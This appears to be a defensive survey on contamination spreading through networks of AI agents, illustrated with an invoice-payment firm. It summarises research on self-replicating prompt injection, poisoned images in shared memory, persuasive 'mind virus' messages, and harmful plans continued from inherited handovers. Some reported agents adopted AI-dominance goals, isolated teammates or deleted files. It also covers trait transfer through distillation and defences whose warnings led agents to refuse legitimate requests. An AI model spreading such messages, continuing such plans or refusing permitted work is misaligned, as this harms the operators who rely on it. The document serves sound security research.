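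Rules are also easier to write for payments, which have an amount and a destination, than for the clicks and keystrokes of an agent operating a website. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes are difficult to write and break easily. Claude Opus 4.6 was most vulnerable in this kind of setting, so rules are hardest to apply where firms may need them most. Where a supplier or bank offers a direct software connection, the firm should prefer it to having an agent use the website.

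In a network, the labels have to stay attached whenever one agent passes data to another. If the reading agent runs CaMeL but sends its results to the checking agent as an ordinary message, the account number arrives without its label, and the checking agent cannot tell that it came from a stranger's email. The agents would need a shared message format that keeps each value labeled with its source, and the paying agent would have to refuse any account number that arrives without a label.

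## How contamination passes between connected systems

A malicious invoice that misleads one agent may cost a firm a single payment. The damage is greater if that agent's output changes how other agents behave. Compromise passes from one system to another only if they share a channel, such as a message, a shared file or a set of training data, and the recipient acts on what it receives rather than just storing it. It spreads further only if the recipient passes it on.

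Suppose the reading agent leaves a note in the supplier record saying that one supplier's invoices no longer need checking. The note has no effect if the checking agent ignores it. If the checking agent follows the note, it is compromised too, and it may compromise a sub-agent by repeating the note to it.

Compromise can take four routes between systems:

- **Copying:** software stores a text or image in memory and later shows it, unchanged, to another agent.
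- **Persuasion:** one agent's messages lead another to take up a goal and spread it.
- **Inherited work:** an agent takes over an unfinished task and carries out the harmful plan it finds there.
- **Training:** a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and the new model picks up traits that nobody can see in the data.

### Channels nobody planned

Operators may not know every channel in their own network. After reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how 14 agent-testing set-ups from 15 public code repositories keep parallel tests apart. Each agent in such a test has its own task and often its own container, a closed-off software environment, so operators can easily assume that the agents cannot communicate.

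With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two containers shared an internal network. Researchers started a small service in one container and read three freshly generated markers from the other. The same kind of attempt failed in Harbor, a testing tool that gives each test a separate network. In the scoring software for the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files.

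No AI model took part in these tests, and the researchers supplied the address of the other container themselves. The tests therefore show that a channel existed, but not that an agent would have found it. An administrator at the invoice firm could run a similar check by writing a random marker from one agent's environment and trying to read it from the others. The check should also include later sessions, because a file left on a shared disk can connect two agents that never run at the same time.

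### Copying through shared memory

The early experiments relied on software that copied material automatically. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images. Each agent kept an album of images from recent chats. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image in its own album.

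In one experiment with a million AI agents, researchers altered an image so that the search software would pick it from an agent's album whatever the agent planned to discuss, and so that the model would produce harmful questions and answers when shown it. They put the image in one agent's album and did not intervene again. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all the agents had the image and were behaving harmfully.

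Saving and retrieving images was part of the design, so no agent had to decide to spread anything. One image could work on every agent because they all used the same model. A network that used several different models or didn't save images from other agents would have been harder to infect this way.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) did something similar with text. Their hostile prompts told an agent to carry out an instruction and to repeat the prompt in its output, so that the next agent would read it too. These self-copying prompts worked better than non-copying ones in most scenarios. Tagging messages as coming from another agent helped when combined with other defences. Both experiments used models that are now years out of date, so they are better evidence of how copying works than of how often it would succeed today.

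### Persuasion by message

An agent can also spread a goal by convincing other agents to adopt it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) uses the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on.

The researchers first tested this with six agents that shared a coding project, each running for 30 turns. One agent's system prompt gave it a belief and told it to spread that belief, and this agent could only send messages. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had another model rewrite them over several generations and kept the most successful versions. Two of the four beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans.

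At the end of a session, each of the other five agents was warned that its context was about to be erased and given one last turn to write in its private memory file. A model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly argued for the belief. This test is strict and is based on the text a later session would read, but it can miss an agent that keeps poor notes. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to memory in the AI welfare trials, apparently because of limited ability.

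The harmless beliefs spread more easily than the harmful ones. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted this belief stopped coding, wrote slogans into shared files and discussed isolating teammates that hadn't joined them. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted its environment. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest.

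#### Longer chains

The researchers then tested whether a message could survive many handovers, or hops. Every agent had a file of standing instructions, which the software placed in its system prompt and which the agent could edit. Two agents talked for ten turns each, after which the software erased their conversation and kept only their files. Each newly infected agent then met a fresh one, for up to ten hops.

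Many messages changed as agents passed them on. A message about American dominance became a remark about agents' dependence on Linux computers. A demand for AI rights became a nonpolitical promise to treat the next agent as real. In one chain, the infection rate stayed about the same while the original belief faded, so agents were still passing something on, but no longer what the attacker had written. Messages changed less when they included an instruction to copy them word for word.

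Other messages in the study asked agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files, or run a script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A message meant to make agents leak secrets failed completely on Haiku. The harmful messages that succeeded disguised their requests. For example, the one that asked agents to delete files described them as a mess left by the computer's previous user. Harmful content therefore spreads less easily when a model can recognise it as harmful, and attackers will try to prevent the model from recognising it.

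Agents that saved the message in their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saved it in another file. The second group mostly failed because they never brought the message up. They started with no memory of the earlier conversation and either overlooked the file or dismissed it. A network in which agents cannot edit their own instructions should be harder to infect.

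Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, refusing to pass the message on and warning the other agent even when the message was in its own instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI dominance in the coding project, was about as easy to infect with the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model that rejects an extreme ideology may still accept a fake maintenance procedure.

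#### The effect of a warning

In the chain experiment, the researchers added a paragraph to the target agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading patterns of thought. The warning almost completely stopped the infections, even when the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its own instructions.

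This is a large benefit for one paragraph of text, but the attacker was fairly weak. The researchers describe their method of evolving messages as basic and unoptimised, and a stronger attacker might get past the warning, as has happened with many defences against prompt injection. The warning also describes a specific sign, a request to spread the message. A false account number comes with no such request, so the warning would probably not help the paying agent spot one.

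Spread was also harder in conditions closer to a public network. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their usual method produced no successful messages. Other posts diluted the hostile one, and the agents were more suspicious. A hybrid attack had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash, but it used an ordinary malicious script to overwrite each agent's instructions. The researchers found several attempts at self-spreading messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They consider mind viruses a real but currently limited risk.

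### Inherited work

An agent that takes over a half-finished task may continue a harmful plan that it would not have started. Wu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace scenarios covering areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. In each scenario the agent had two tools for inspecting the situation, a third for taking a prohibited action and a fourth for resolving the problem safely.

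The researchers ran three versions of every scenario. In the normal version, the agent received a legitimate task. In the direct version, a user asked for the prohibited action. In the inherited version, the agent received a history in which a user had made the same harmful request and an earlier agent had inspected the situation and written the command for the prohibited action, but not yet run it. The new message was only "Continue". A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals had produced these histories. A protected log recorded the tested agent's actions, so harmful words alone did not count.

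| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (modified) | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The 95% comes from the same modified model that wrote the histories, and that model also obeyed almost every direct request, so the other three models are more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in nine scenarios where it had not done so after a direct request, and the reverse never happened. A model's refusals in an ordinary safety test may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when it continues somebody else's work.

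A command at the end of the history seems to matter more than the reasoning that led to it. The researchers cut the histories short at various points and gave them to two of the models. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it stopped in the middle of text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm with any shortened history, but it completed none of these tasks safely because it ran out of time or left them unresolved.

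Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations but tested none of them. The recipient may assume that somebody has already approved the plan, or it may just carry on with the next step. The accurate information in the history may make the harmful command seem more justified than it is. A complete command may also influence a model more than a description of the same action does.

The experiment did not show compromise spreading through a network. The researchers inserted the histories themselves, so no agent had to find another agent or pass anything on. They tested the channels and the inherited work separately, and they say the two sets of tests together do not demonstrate an outbreak. They ran each scenario only once for each model and version. Agents took no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, so the results cannot show how rarely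 agents act harmfully on their own.

The artificial histories also differ from normal messages between agents because the software presented the earlier work as the recipient's own recent history, with the harmful user request still in it. This is more like a new session resuming an interrupted task than the reading agent sending the checking agent a message. At the invoice firm, the nearest equivalent would be a replacement paying agent that starts after a crash and finds a payment ready to send. That agent should check who authorised the payment before sending it, even if the command looks complete.

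### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can make a cheaper model or transfer a skill. It can also transfer traits unrelated to the content of the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025).

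In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out any output containing anything except numbers and basic punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before training. Copies trained on numbers the model produced without the owl prompt showed no comparable change.

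A more serious trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on other subjects. They had this model produce number sequences and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8%, even though a filter had removed wrong answers and anything suspicious.

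#### Why the base model matters

In these experiments, traits passed reliably only when teacher and student began as the same model or as closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In a simple case, both models start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small step d. Let J be the matrix that describes how much a slight change in each weight changes each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd.

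If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, its first small step is in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is d · JᵀJd, which equals |Jd|² and so can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights whatever the outputs are about, unless the teacher's step had no effect on those outputs. If the two models start with different weights, they don't share one J and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step, and real training takes many.

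Later work found that a shared starting point helps but isn't always necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of small open models. The last column shows how much the probability of naming the animal rose among the students that passed this test.

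| How teacher and student differed | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |

With numbers alone, transfer between different models was real but usually tiny. Same-model pairs no longer had a consistent advantage when the student wrote text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next token, a method that developers increasingly use. With this method, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of these models were small, and the traits were simple ones such as a liking for bears.

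#### How reliable the effect is

Other researchers have found subliminal learning less dependable than the owl result suggests. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect, but found it stronger for some traits than others and almost absent in one model. The study couldn't repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because the training service they used is no longer available.

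Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, an efficient training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. The effect in the 2026 experiments also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt, close to the 9% of an untrained model. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could therefore easily miss a trait that appears under another.

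Reading the data isn't a good way to find the trait. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and these still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, even though they contained no suspicious sequence for a filter to remove. Examining the student's weights may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

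A model doesn't normally pick up the trait just by reading the numbers. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change. The invoice firm's agents can therefore exchange account numbers without this particular risk. The risk arises if the firm trains a new checking agent on the old one's decisions, especially if both use the same base model. Removing the bad decisions from the data may not be enough, so the firm should also record which model produced the data and find out whether that model was sound.

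### Why an agent may trust its peers

An agent in a network has to act on some of what other agents send it. For example, an agent that makes payments couldn't do its job if it treated every approval as untrusted. A delegated task can also look as though it came from an authorised user.

There is little direct evidence on how much more an agent trusts a peer. The best comes from the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Infections fell substantially when the opening prompt told agents that they had joined a network and would meet new agents there. One agent objected that it couldn't verify who its partner was. Partners were equally unknown in the standard version, so the description of the setting alone changed how much agents trusted their partners. This suggests that operators should tell agents plainly which messages come from unverified sources.

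Confirming the sender's identity does not solve the problem, because a genuine message may come from a compromised agent. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a plan inherited from an earlier agent may contain useful facts but does not give the next agent permission to act. The checking agent can use the amount the reading agent extracted without accepting its request to change the supplier's account.

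### Why checks at the edge miss contamination

Many organisations put their strongest checks where outside material enters the network. The invoice firm, for example, might scan every email before the receiving agent saves it. This helps against an outsider's attack, but the firm scans each email only once and does not scan what the agents later write to one another.

The text may also change after it enters. In the chain experiments, an early message about the superiority of AI changed over later hops into a casual offer to write monitoring scripts. A filter that recognised the original would probably have let the later version through. Yang and colleagues note that an input can be safe when it arrives and become harmful once it reaches an agent with more authority or stays in shared state. Harmless pieces of text can also become harmful when agents combine them, so a scanner may have no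 single hostile item to find.

Some contamination enters through channels that a system's boundary checks are designed to accept. For example, a supplier's compromised billing agent can send a false account number from the correct address with a valid signature. A model trained on a compromised model's outputs can also arrive as an approved product with the inherited trait in its weights.

In other cases, contamination spreads without anything crossing the outer boundary of the firm's systems. An agent may make a bad plan on its own and leave it for the next agent, or two agents may share a network when the firm thought they were on separate ones. To catch these cases, the firm must check what passes between its own agents. The most useful place to start is just before the paying agent sends money, because a harmful instruction can do the most damage there, whichever route it took.

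## Containing contamination and repairing the network

Contamination grows when each compromised agent compromises, on average, more than one other. Operators can lower that average by reducing contact between agents, making agents harder to mislead, or finding compromised agents sooner. These measures limit the spread, but they don't undo what compromised agents have already written, approved or paid.

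### The growth condition

Suppose a compromised agent meets k others before somebody resets or isolates it, and passes the fault to each with probability p. On average it causes kp new cases, and each of those causes kp more, so the expected number of cases in the nth generation is (kp)^n. The generations tend to grow if kp is above one. If kp is below one, the spread tends to die out, and the expected total, including the first case, is 1 + kp + (kp)² + … = 1/(1 − kp).

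For example, if k is 10 and p is 0.16, each case causes 1.6 new ones, and the fifth generation has about 10 cases. If p is 0.02 instead, each case causes 0.2 new ones, and the whole outbreak averages 1.25 cases.

Chance matters a lot early in an outbreak. Even if each compromised agent compromises 1.6 others on average, the first agent has a 17% chance of compromising nobody (0.84^10), and the outbreak has about a 31% chance of dying out without any intervention. A company that has seen two outbreaks die out may therefore have been lucky.

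Equivalently, Papadopoulos and colleagues write that infections from a self-spreading message tend to grow if each agent meets more than 1/p others. At the infection rates in their chain experiment, this would take two meetings per agent if agents saved the message in their standing instructions, and about six if they saved it in another file.

The growth condition is useful for a company with hundreds of agents. The invoice firm has only four, and it can lose money as soon as the fault reaches the paying agent. If the fault has to cross three handovers and has a 50% chance of crossing each, it reaches that agent 12.5% of the time. Halving the chance at any one handover halves that figure.

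### Infection and recovery

Gu and colleagues included recovery in the model they built for their image-sharing agents. In each chat, a carrier that asks the question infects a clean partner with probability β. Each carrier also recovers with probability γ per round. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, a given chat pairs a carrier asking with a clean agent answering with probability c(1 − c). There is one chat for every two agents, so the share changes at the rate

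dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

When β is no more than 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start.

This threshold is the growth condition in different symbols. A carrier lasts 1/γ rounds on average and asks questions in half of them, so k is 1/(2γ). With p = β, the condition kp > 1 becomes β > 2γ.

The model also shows why slow cleaning can fail. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, each carrier recovers after ten rounds on average, yet 75% of the network stays contaminated because recovered agents keep catching the fault again. Raising γ to 0.4 would end the outbreak.

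A network's large size does little to slow the spread. In the model, if infection is certain and agents never recover, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. A response that waits for a weekly meeting would probably come too late.

In the simulations, a full album dropped its oldest image, so agents recovered once the harmful image was gone. In one set of tests, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents behaving harmfully in round 16 from 85% to 44%. The share still reached 90% by about round 24, so the smaller album slowed the spread but didn't stop it.

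### What the two models leave out

Both calculations treat agents as interchangeable. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with 20 workers that never contact one another. The 21 agents have 1.9 contacts each on average, and with p = 0.3 that suggests 0.57 new cases per case. But a compromised worker has a 30% chance of compromising the coordinator, which would then compromise 5.7 of the other 19 workers on average. One compromised worker therefore leads to about 1.7 more, so the outbreak can grow even though the 0.57 average suggests it will die out.

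Wu and colleagues handle such differences with a matrix of the expected number of new cases each type of agent causes in every other type. The matrix's spectral radius, a measure of long-run growth, replaces kp. They warn that repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and limited capacity can shift the threshold, and that testing a single handover is not enough to determine it.

An agent that writes to shared memory can influence other agents after it stops running. If the reading agent writes a false note in the supplier record and the firm resets the agent an hour later, the note can still mislead an agent that starts next month. In such cases, the useful measure is how many agents read the note before someone removes it.

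Network membership can also change during an outbreak. A compromised agent may create sub-agents that inherit its instructions, and a reset agent can develop the same fault again. There is little evidence on how much this matters, because 42 of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined kept membership fixed.

### How the measures combine

Isolation and network layout reduce k. Faster detection does too, because it gives a compromised agent less time to contact others. Warnings and resistant models reduce p. The table applies each measure to the illustrative case.

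| Measure | k | p | New cases per case | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | No limit in the model |
| Isolation that halves contacts | 5 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Detection in half the time | 5 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 5 |
| A warning that halves p | 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Isolation and a warning | 5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Once each case causes fewer than one new case on average, lowering that number further is still worthwhile because new outbreaks keep starting. If a network runs 50,000 tasks a month and one in 10,000 goes wrong by itself, it will have about five first cases a month. These lead to about 25 cases in total if each case causes 0.8 new ones, but only about 8 if each causes 0.4. Wu and colleagues point out that making first cases rarer does not change the threshold, so a low failure rate in ordinary tests is weak evidence of how far a failure would spread.

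### Isolation and network layout

The software has to enforce the isolation shown on the network diagram. In a test of a coding agent, Wu and colleagues switched off networking for the receiving container. The unwanted transfer then failed, and commands inside the container still worked. A task that needs the internet would require a narrower restriction.

The invoice firm could restrict the paying agent to requests from the checking agent. It could also divide the agents' memory by supplier, so that a false note about one supplier never reaches an agent working on another. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that dividing memory and privileges may hold up better than general prompt filtering. Their paper is a survey, so this is a judgement about the direction of research, not a measured result.

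Splitting up the work can also make agents worse at recognising harm, because an agent that receives only a harmless-looking step has little reason to refuse it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful user requests to 13 arrangements of agents. A single browser agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 10% of the harmful tasks. When a coordinator divided the same tasks between two specialists, the system completed 38%. These results are relevant to any layout that restricts what each agent sees, although the study did not test contamination.

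No layout was safest for every kind of work. A coordinator that gave one executor a single action at a time completed only 3% of the harmful browser tasks, but 25% of the harmful coding tasks, where a single agent completed 9%. The invoice firm should therefore limit who can contact the paying agent, but still give whoever approves a payment the original invoice and the account's history.

Using a mix of models does not reliably stop contamination from spreading. Gu and colleagues simulated a network in which half the agents used one model and half used another. A hostile image designed to work against both models infected almost all the agents. An attacker who didn't know which models a network used would find this harder.

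### Resistance and the security tax

A warning was the most effective defence in the chain experiment. Giving agents a coding task also reduced the spread, but it is not a reliable defence because it worked mainly by distracting infected agents from passing the message on.

Agents that distrust other agents may also refuse legitimate work. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this side effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had started a normal project, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They tested five OpenAI models under five conditions each, running 36 simulations for every pairing of model and condition.

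Two of the defences were safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious request safely. In one such memory, somebody asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address. The passive vaccine showed the agent refusing, and the active one also showed it warning its colleagues.

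In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how often agents followed harmless but unusual instructions. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

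The safety instructions made the laboratory safer on average, but agents accepted far fewer harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion under the active instructions, but it accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. GPT-3.5 became less safe with either set of instructions. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation, so the loss of cooperation depends on the defence used.

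These models are old, the attacks were simple, and accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of cooperation. The difference in safety between the active vaccine and the active instructions is also within the margin of error. The large drop in cooperation is harder to dismiss. If the checking agent rejected nearly half of all unusual but genuine invoices, the firm's staff would soon look for a way round it. Before adding a warning, the firm should test it on genuine invoices that look odd, such as one from a supplier that has just changed its name.

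### Finding a compromised agent

Some detectors look for unusual message patterns. They represent each agent as a point and each exchange as a line between two points, and a model is trained to flag agents whose messages or connections look abnormal. This can work without access to the agents' internals, but it works poorly if the hostile messages look normal, or if the detector is designed for agents that take turns but they act at irregular times.

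Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, instead examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Their system, AcMAS, works in four steps:

1. It records the activations in the model's final layer for many responses from agents known to be working normally.
2. It scales these to the same length and averages them to get a normal pattern.
3. It measures how far the direction of each new response's activations differs from that pattern.
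4. It flags the agent if the difference exceeds a threshold that the researchers set using separate test data.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the compromised agents and most of the agents it flags are compromised.

| Detector | Agents take turns | Agents act at irregular times |
|---|---|---|
| Message patterns | 0.72 | 0.38 |
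| Activations (AcMAS) | 0.94 | 0.93 |

AcMAS can also correct an agent without removing it, by shifting its activations towards the normal pattern. With this correction, the network completed 97% of its tasks, compared with 83% under defences that isolate suspected agents. Isolation therefore leaves more tasks unfinished, especially when no other agent can do the isolated agent's job.

Like a search for backdoors, the method needs access to the model's internals. It also needs a separate normal pattern for each model. Correcting activations doesn't change files the agent has already written, and the agent may read them again later.

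A high F1 score in a test with many compromised agents doesn't guarantee useful alarms in a network where compromise is rare. Suppose a detector catches 94% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are compromised, it will raise 94 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The first response to an alarm should therefore be reversible and cause little disruption, such as holding the agent's outgoing messages while someone investigates.

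Imperfect detection can still stop growth. In the case with k = 10 and p = 0.16, suppose agents meet two others an hour and are normally reset after five hours. If a detector isolates half of the compromised agents within an hour, the average number of new cases per compromised agent falls from 1.6 to 0.96. This assumes that the detector misses agents at random. If a hostile message produces behaviour the detector can't recognise, it may miss every agent the message reaches, and the average stays at 1.6.

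### Quarantine

Once operators find a compromised agent, they should stop it from sending messages, writing to shared state and using its permissions. Wu and colleagues recommend these steps and add that the agent must not control the logs or the monitor that can stop it. They have not tested how well the steps work together. Operators should also copy the agent's memory and instructions before resetting it, because they will need the copy to find out what the agent affected.

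A reset has to restore an agent's standing instructions and private memory as well as erase its conversation, because a hostile message can survive in the agent's files, as it did in the chain experiment.

If several agents share the contaminated material, the firm should pause them all before cleaning any of them. Otherwise, a cleaned agent may read the false note again or receive it from an agent that is still contaminated.

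Some defences against image-borne infections give every agent a shared "cure" image. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) notes that agents then keep retrieving the cure instead of returning to their normal varied behaviour, much as infected agents keep retrieving the hostile image. The paper proposes diagnosing the infected agents and cleaning only those.

### Tracing what the agent affected

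Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery. After stopping the source, operators still have to find copies of the contaminated material and anything produced from it, revoke any authority that agents passed on, repair the shared state and check that the system is safe again.

Suppose the reading agent puts a false account number in the supplier record on Monday, and the firm notices on Thursday. By then the checking agent has copied the number into its memory, a sub-agent has included it in a payment schedule, and the paying agent has sent three payments. Deleting the number from the supplier record doesn't remove it from the checking agent's memory or the payment schedule.

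Searching for the false number will find exact copies but miss a note such as "this supplier's new bank details are confirmed", which came from the same mistake and could lead an agent to approve the number again. To find such notes, the firm needs provenance records that show which agent read each item and what it wrote afterwards. Investigators can start at Monday's change and follow these records forward to every message, file and action that depended on it.

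Such records are rare even in research. Of the 20 security evaluations in Yang and colleagues' review that recorded complete runs, only one reported an explicit graph of what depended on what. Without such a graph, it is safest to treat everything a contaminated agent wrote after Monday as suspect. That may be manageable with four agents, but in a busy network most of the stored memory could soon be suspect.

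A dependency doesn't prove that the false number caused a later action. The checking agent may have read the number and approved an unrelated invoice for good reasons. Investigators can rerun the decision in an isolated copy of the system without the false number to see whether the result changes. They should repeat the test, since a model may answer differently each time.

### Revoking authority

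Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the permissions it has given others. If the paying agent gave a sub-agent a temporary payment key, the key may keep working after the paying agent stops. The firm has to cancel that key, any passwords the agents could read, and any approved payments still waiting to go out. The October attack on LiteLLM, for example, relied on a leaked key that nobody had cancelled.

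Permissions are easier to revoke if each one records who granted it, for what task and from which earlier permission. The firm can then cancel the original permission and have the software refuse every permission derived from it. Short expiry times help when the records are incomplete. Neither measure helps if the sub-agent has already used its key to create a separate account, so investigators also need to review what each agent did with its authority.

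### Rolling back memory

The simplest repair is to restore shared memory from a copy saved before the contamination began, which requires the firm to know when it began. If the false number arrived on Monday but a hostile instruction reached the reading agent the previous Friday, Sunday's copy may already contain the instruction.

Rollback also removes legitimate work. Suppose agents and clerks made 400 changes to the supplier record after the last clean copy, and three of them depended on the false number. The firm can restore the copy and reapply the other 397 if the provenance records are good enough to separate them. Otherwise, a clerk may have to compare the changes with the original documents.

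Jing and colleagues note that rollback is much harder with several agents than with one. The agents' memories have to match after the repair. If the firm restores the supplier record but not the checking agent's memory, that agent may see the correct account number as an error and change it back.

Rolling back memory doesn't repair a model that the firm has already trained on the contaminated agent's decisions. The firm would have to return to an earlier version of that model or retrain it on data from a trusted source. The three payments are outside the system, so the firm can only ask its bank to recover them.

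### Verifying the repair

An agent that runs normally after a restart may still have false information in its memory, so asking it whether it is clean proves little. The firm should check the outcome it wants to protect, in this case that payments go to the right accounts. A clerk can check every account changed since the last clean copy against the signed contract, or call the supplier on a number from that contract.

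Checking a sample can miss errors. If a clerk checks 300 accounts chosen at random from a large record and finds no errors, up to about 1% of the accounts could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. It is better to check every account that the contaminated agents could have changed and sample only the rest.

The firm should also send the original hostile invoice through an isolated copy of the repaired system, with payments switched off. If the agents change the supplier's account again, the cleanup did not remove the vulnerability that the invoice exploited, and the firm should fix it before reconnecting the paying agent to the bank.

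## Independent checks and the conditions they need

A false account number does less harm if another agent notices it before the firm pays. Having several systems check one another is often proposed for all four sources of compromise. This works well when the checkers make unrelated mistakes, but adds little when one fault causes errors in all of them.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose the invoice firm replaces its checking agent with five and goes by the majority. Each one misjudges 10% of invoices, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong, which has a probability of

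10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

Now suppose that on 5% of invoices something misleads all five, such as a false account number in the supplier record they all consult. The majority is always wrong on those invoices and wrong 0.86% of the time on the rest, so its overall error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%.

| Checkers | Wrong majority, independent mistakes | Wrong majority, with a 5% common cause |
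|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

Adding more checkers cannot bring the last column below 5%, but if the firm keeps five checkers and halves the common cause, the figure falls to 3.3%.

A stricter voting rule doesn't help either. If all five had to approve and their mistakes were independent, the firm would pay only one bad invoice in 100,000, but it would hold up 41% of good ones. It would still pay any bad invoice that misled all five.

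### How often AI models fail together

The 5% in this example is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. On 5.1% of the questions, all nine models were wrong. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent models with similar error rates.

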